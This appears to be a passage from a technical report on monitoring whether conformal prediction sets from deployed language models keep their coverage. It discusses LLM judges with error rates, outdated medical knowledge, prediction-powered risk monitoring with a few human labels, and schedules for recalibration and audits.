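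Suppose a model is used to judge whether each prediction set has missed the correct answer, and it is wrong in 8% of cases, whether or not the set has missed. If the true miss rate is 10%, the measured rate will be 0.10 × 0.92 + 0.90 × 0.08, or 16.4%, which would look like a serious loss of coverage. If the true rate is 20%, the measured rate will be 24.8%. A company that knows the judge's error rate can correct for it, but telling the two measured rates apart takes about 134 answers, instead of 70 with a perfect judge.

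Concept shift creates a worse problem, because the judge may be out of date too. A judge that still relies on the 2011 verdict on antibiotics marks the outdated answer as right, so the reported miss rate doesn't change.

Giving the judge the new evidence helps but may not be enough. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old and new versions of 1,709 medical recommendations. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully included them in only 77.9% of its answers. When GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5 each judged a smaller model's answers, they agreed on clinical correctness in 90.0% of cases. Both may rely on the same outdated sources, so their agreement doesn't show that either was right.

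A few human labels can correct the judge's bias. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the miss rate as

rate according to the model on many new questions + (rate according to people − rate according to the model) on a few others.

For example, suppose the model's labels give a miss rate of 16% on 1,500 questions. On 100 other questions, the model's labels give 17% and people's labels give 11%. Subtracting that 6-point difference from 16% gives an estimate of 10%. In its basic form, this estimate is right on average however bad the model's labels are, provided that people label a random sample and know the current answers. The monitor then raises an alarm in the same way as Podkopaev and Ramdas's.

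Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, with one true label and 15 model-made labels at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed its limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 when they used true labels alone. Better labelling models shortened the delay, but even with the best, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450, so the system would have kept making a false statement for about 170 steps.

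### When to recalibrate

A company that updates its own model knows about the change without running a test, so it can rerun its labelled questions and recalibrate before it releases a new version or changes the settings.

A company that uses someone else's model can watch for unannounced updates by running a fixed set of calibration questions every day and comparing the correct answers' scores with those from earlier runs. Because the questions stay the same, a change larger than the usual sampling variation means the model or its settings have changed.

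Neither routine detects new kinds of questions or outdated answers, so the company also needs regular audits, and how often it runs them depends on how many extra misses it can tolerate. If it handles 1,000 questions a day and coverage falls to 80%, about 100 more sets a day miss the right answer. A weekly audit of 70 answers has a 77% chance of detecting the drop the first time and about a 95% chance within two audits. By the second audit, there could be 1,400 extra misses.

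Vovk and colleagues suggest retraining when any of three martingales, each with a different calibration set, exceeds 100. If nothing changes, the chance that this ever happens is at most 3%. The company could also recalibrate after an alarm, but if the questions have changed, it needs labelled examples of the new ones to do so.

After each update, the martingale should restart with scores from the new model, because a mixture of old and new scores could set off an alarm even if coverage is back at 90%. Restarting is harder for a model that keeps learning while in use. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions the value of assuming exchangeable scores when the monitored model produces those scores and keeps adapting. An alarm might then mean only that the model has learned something.
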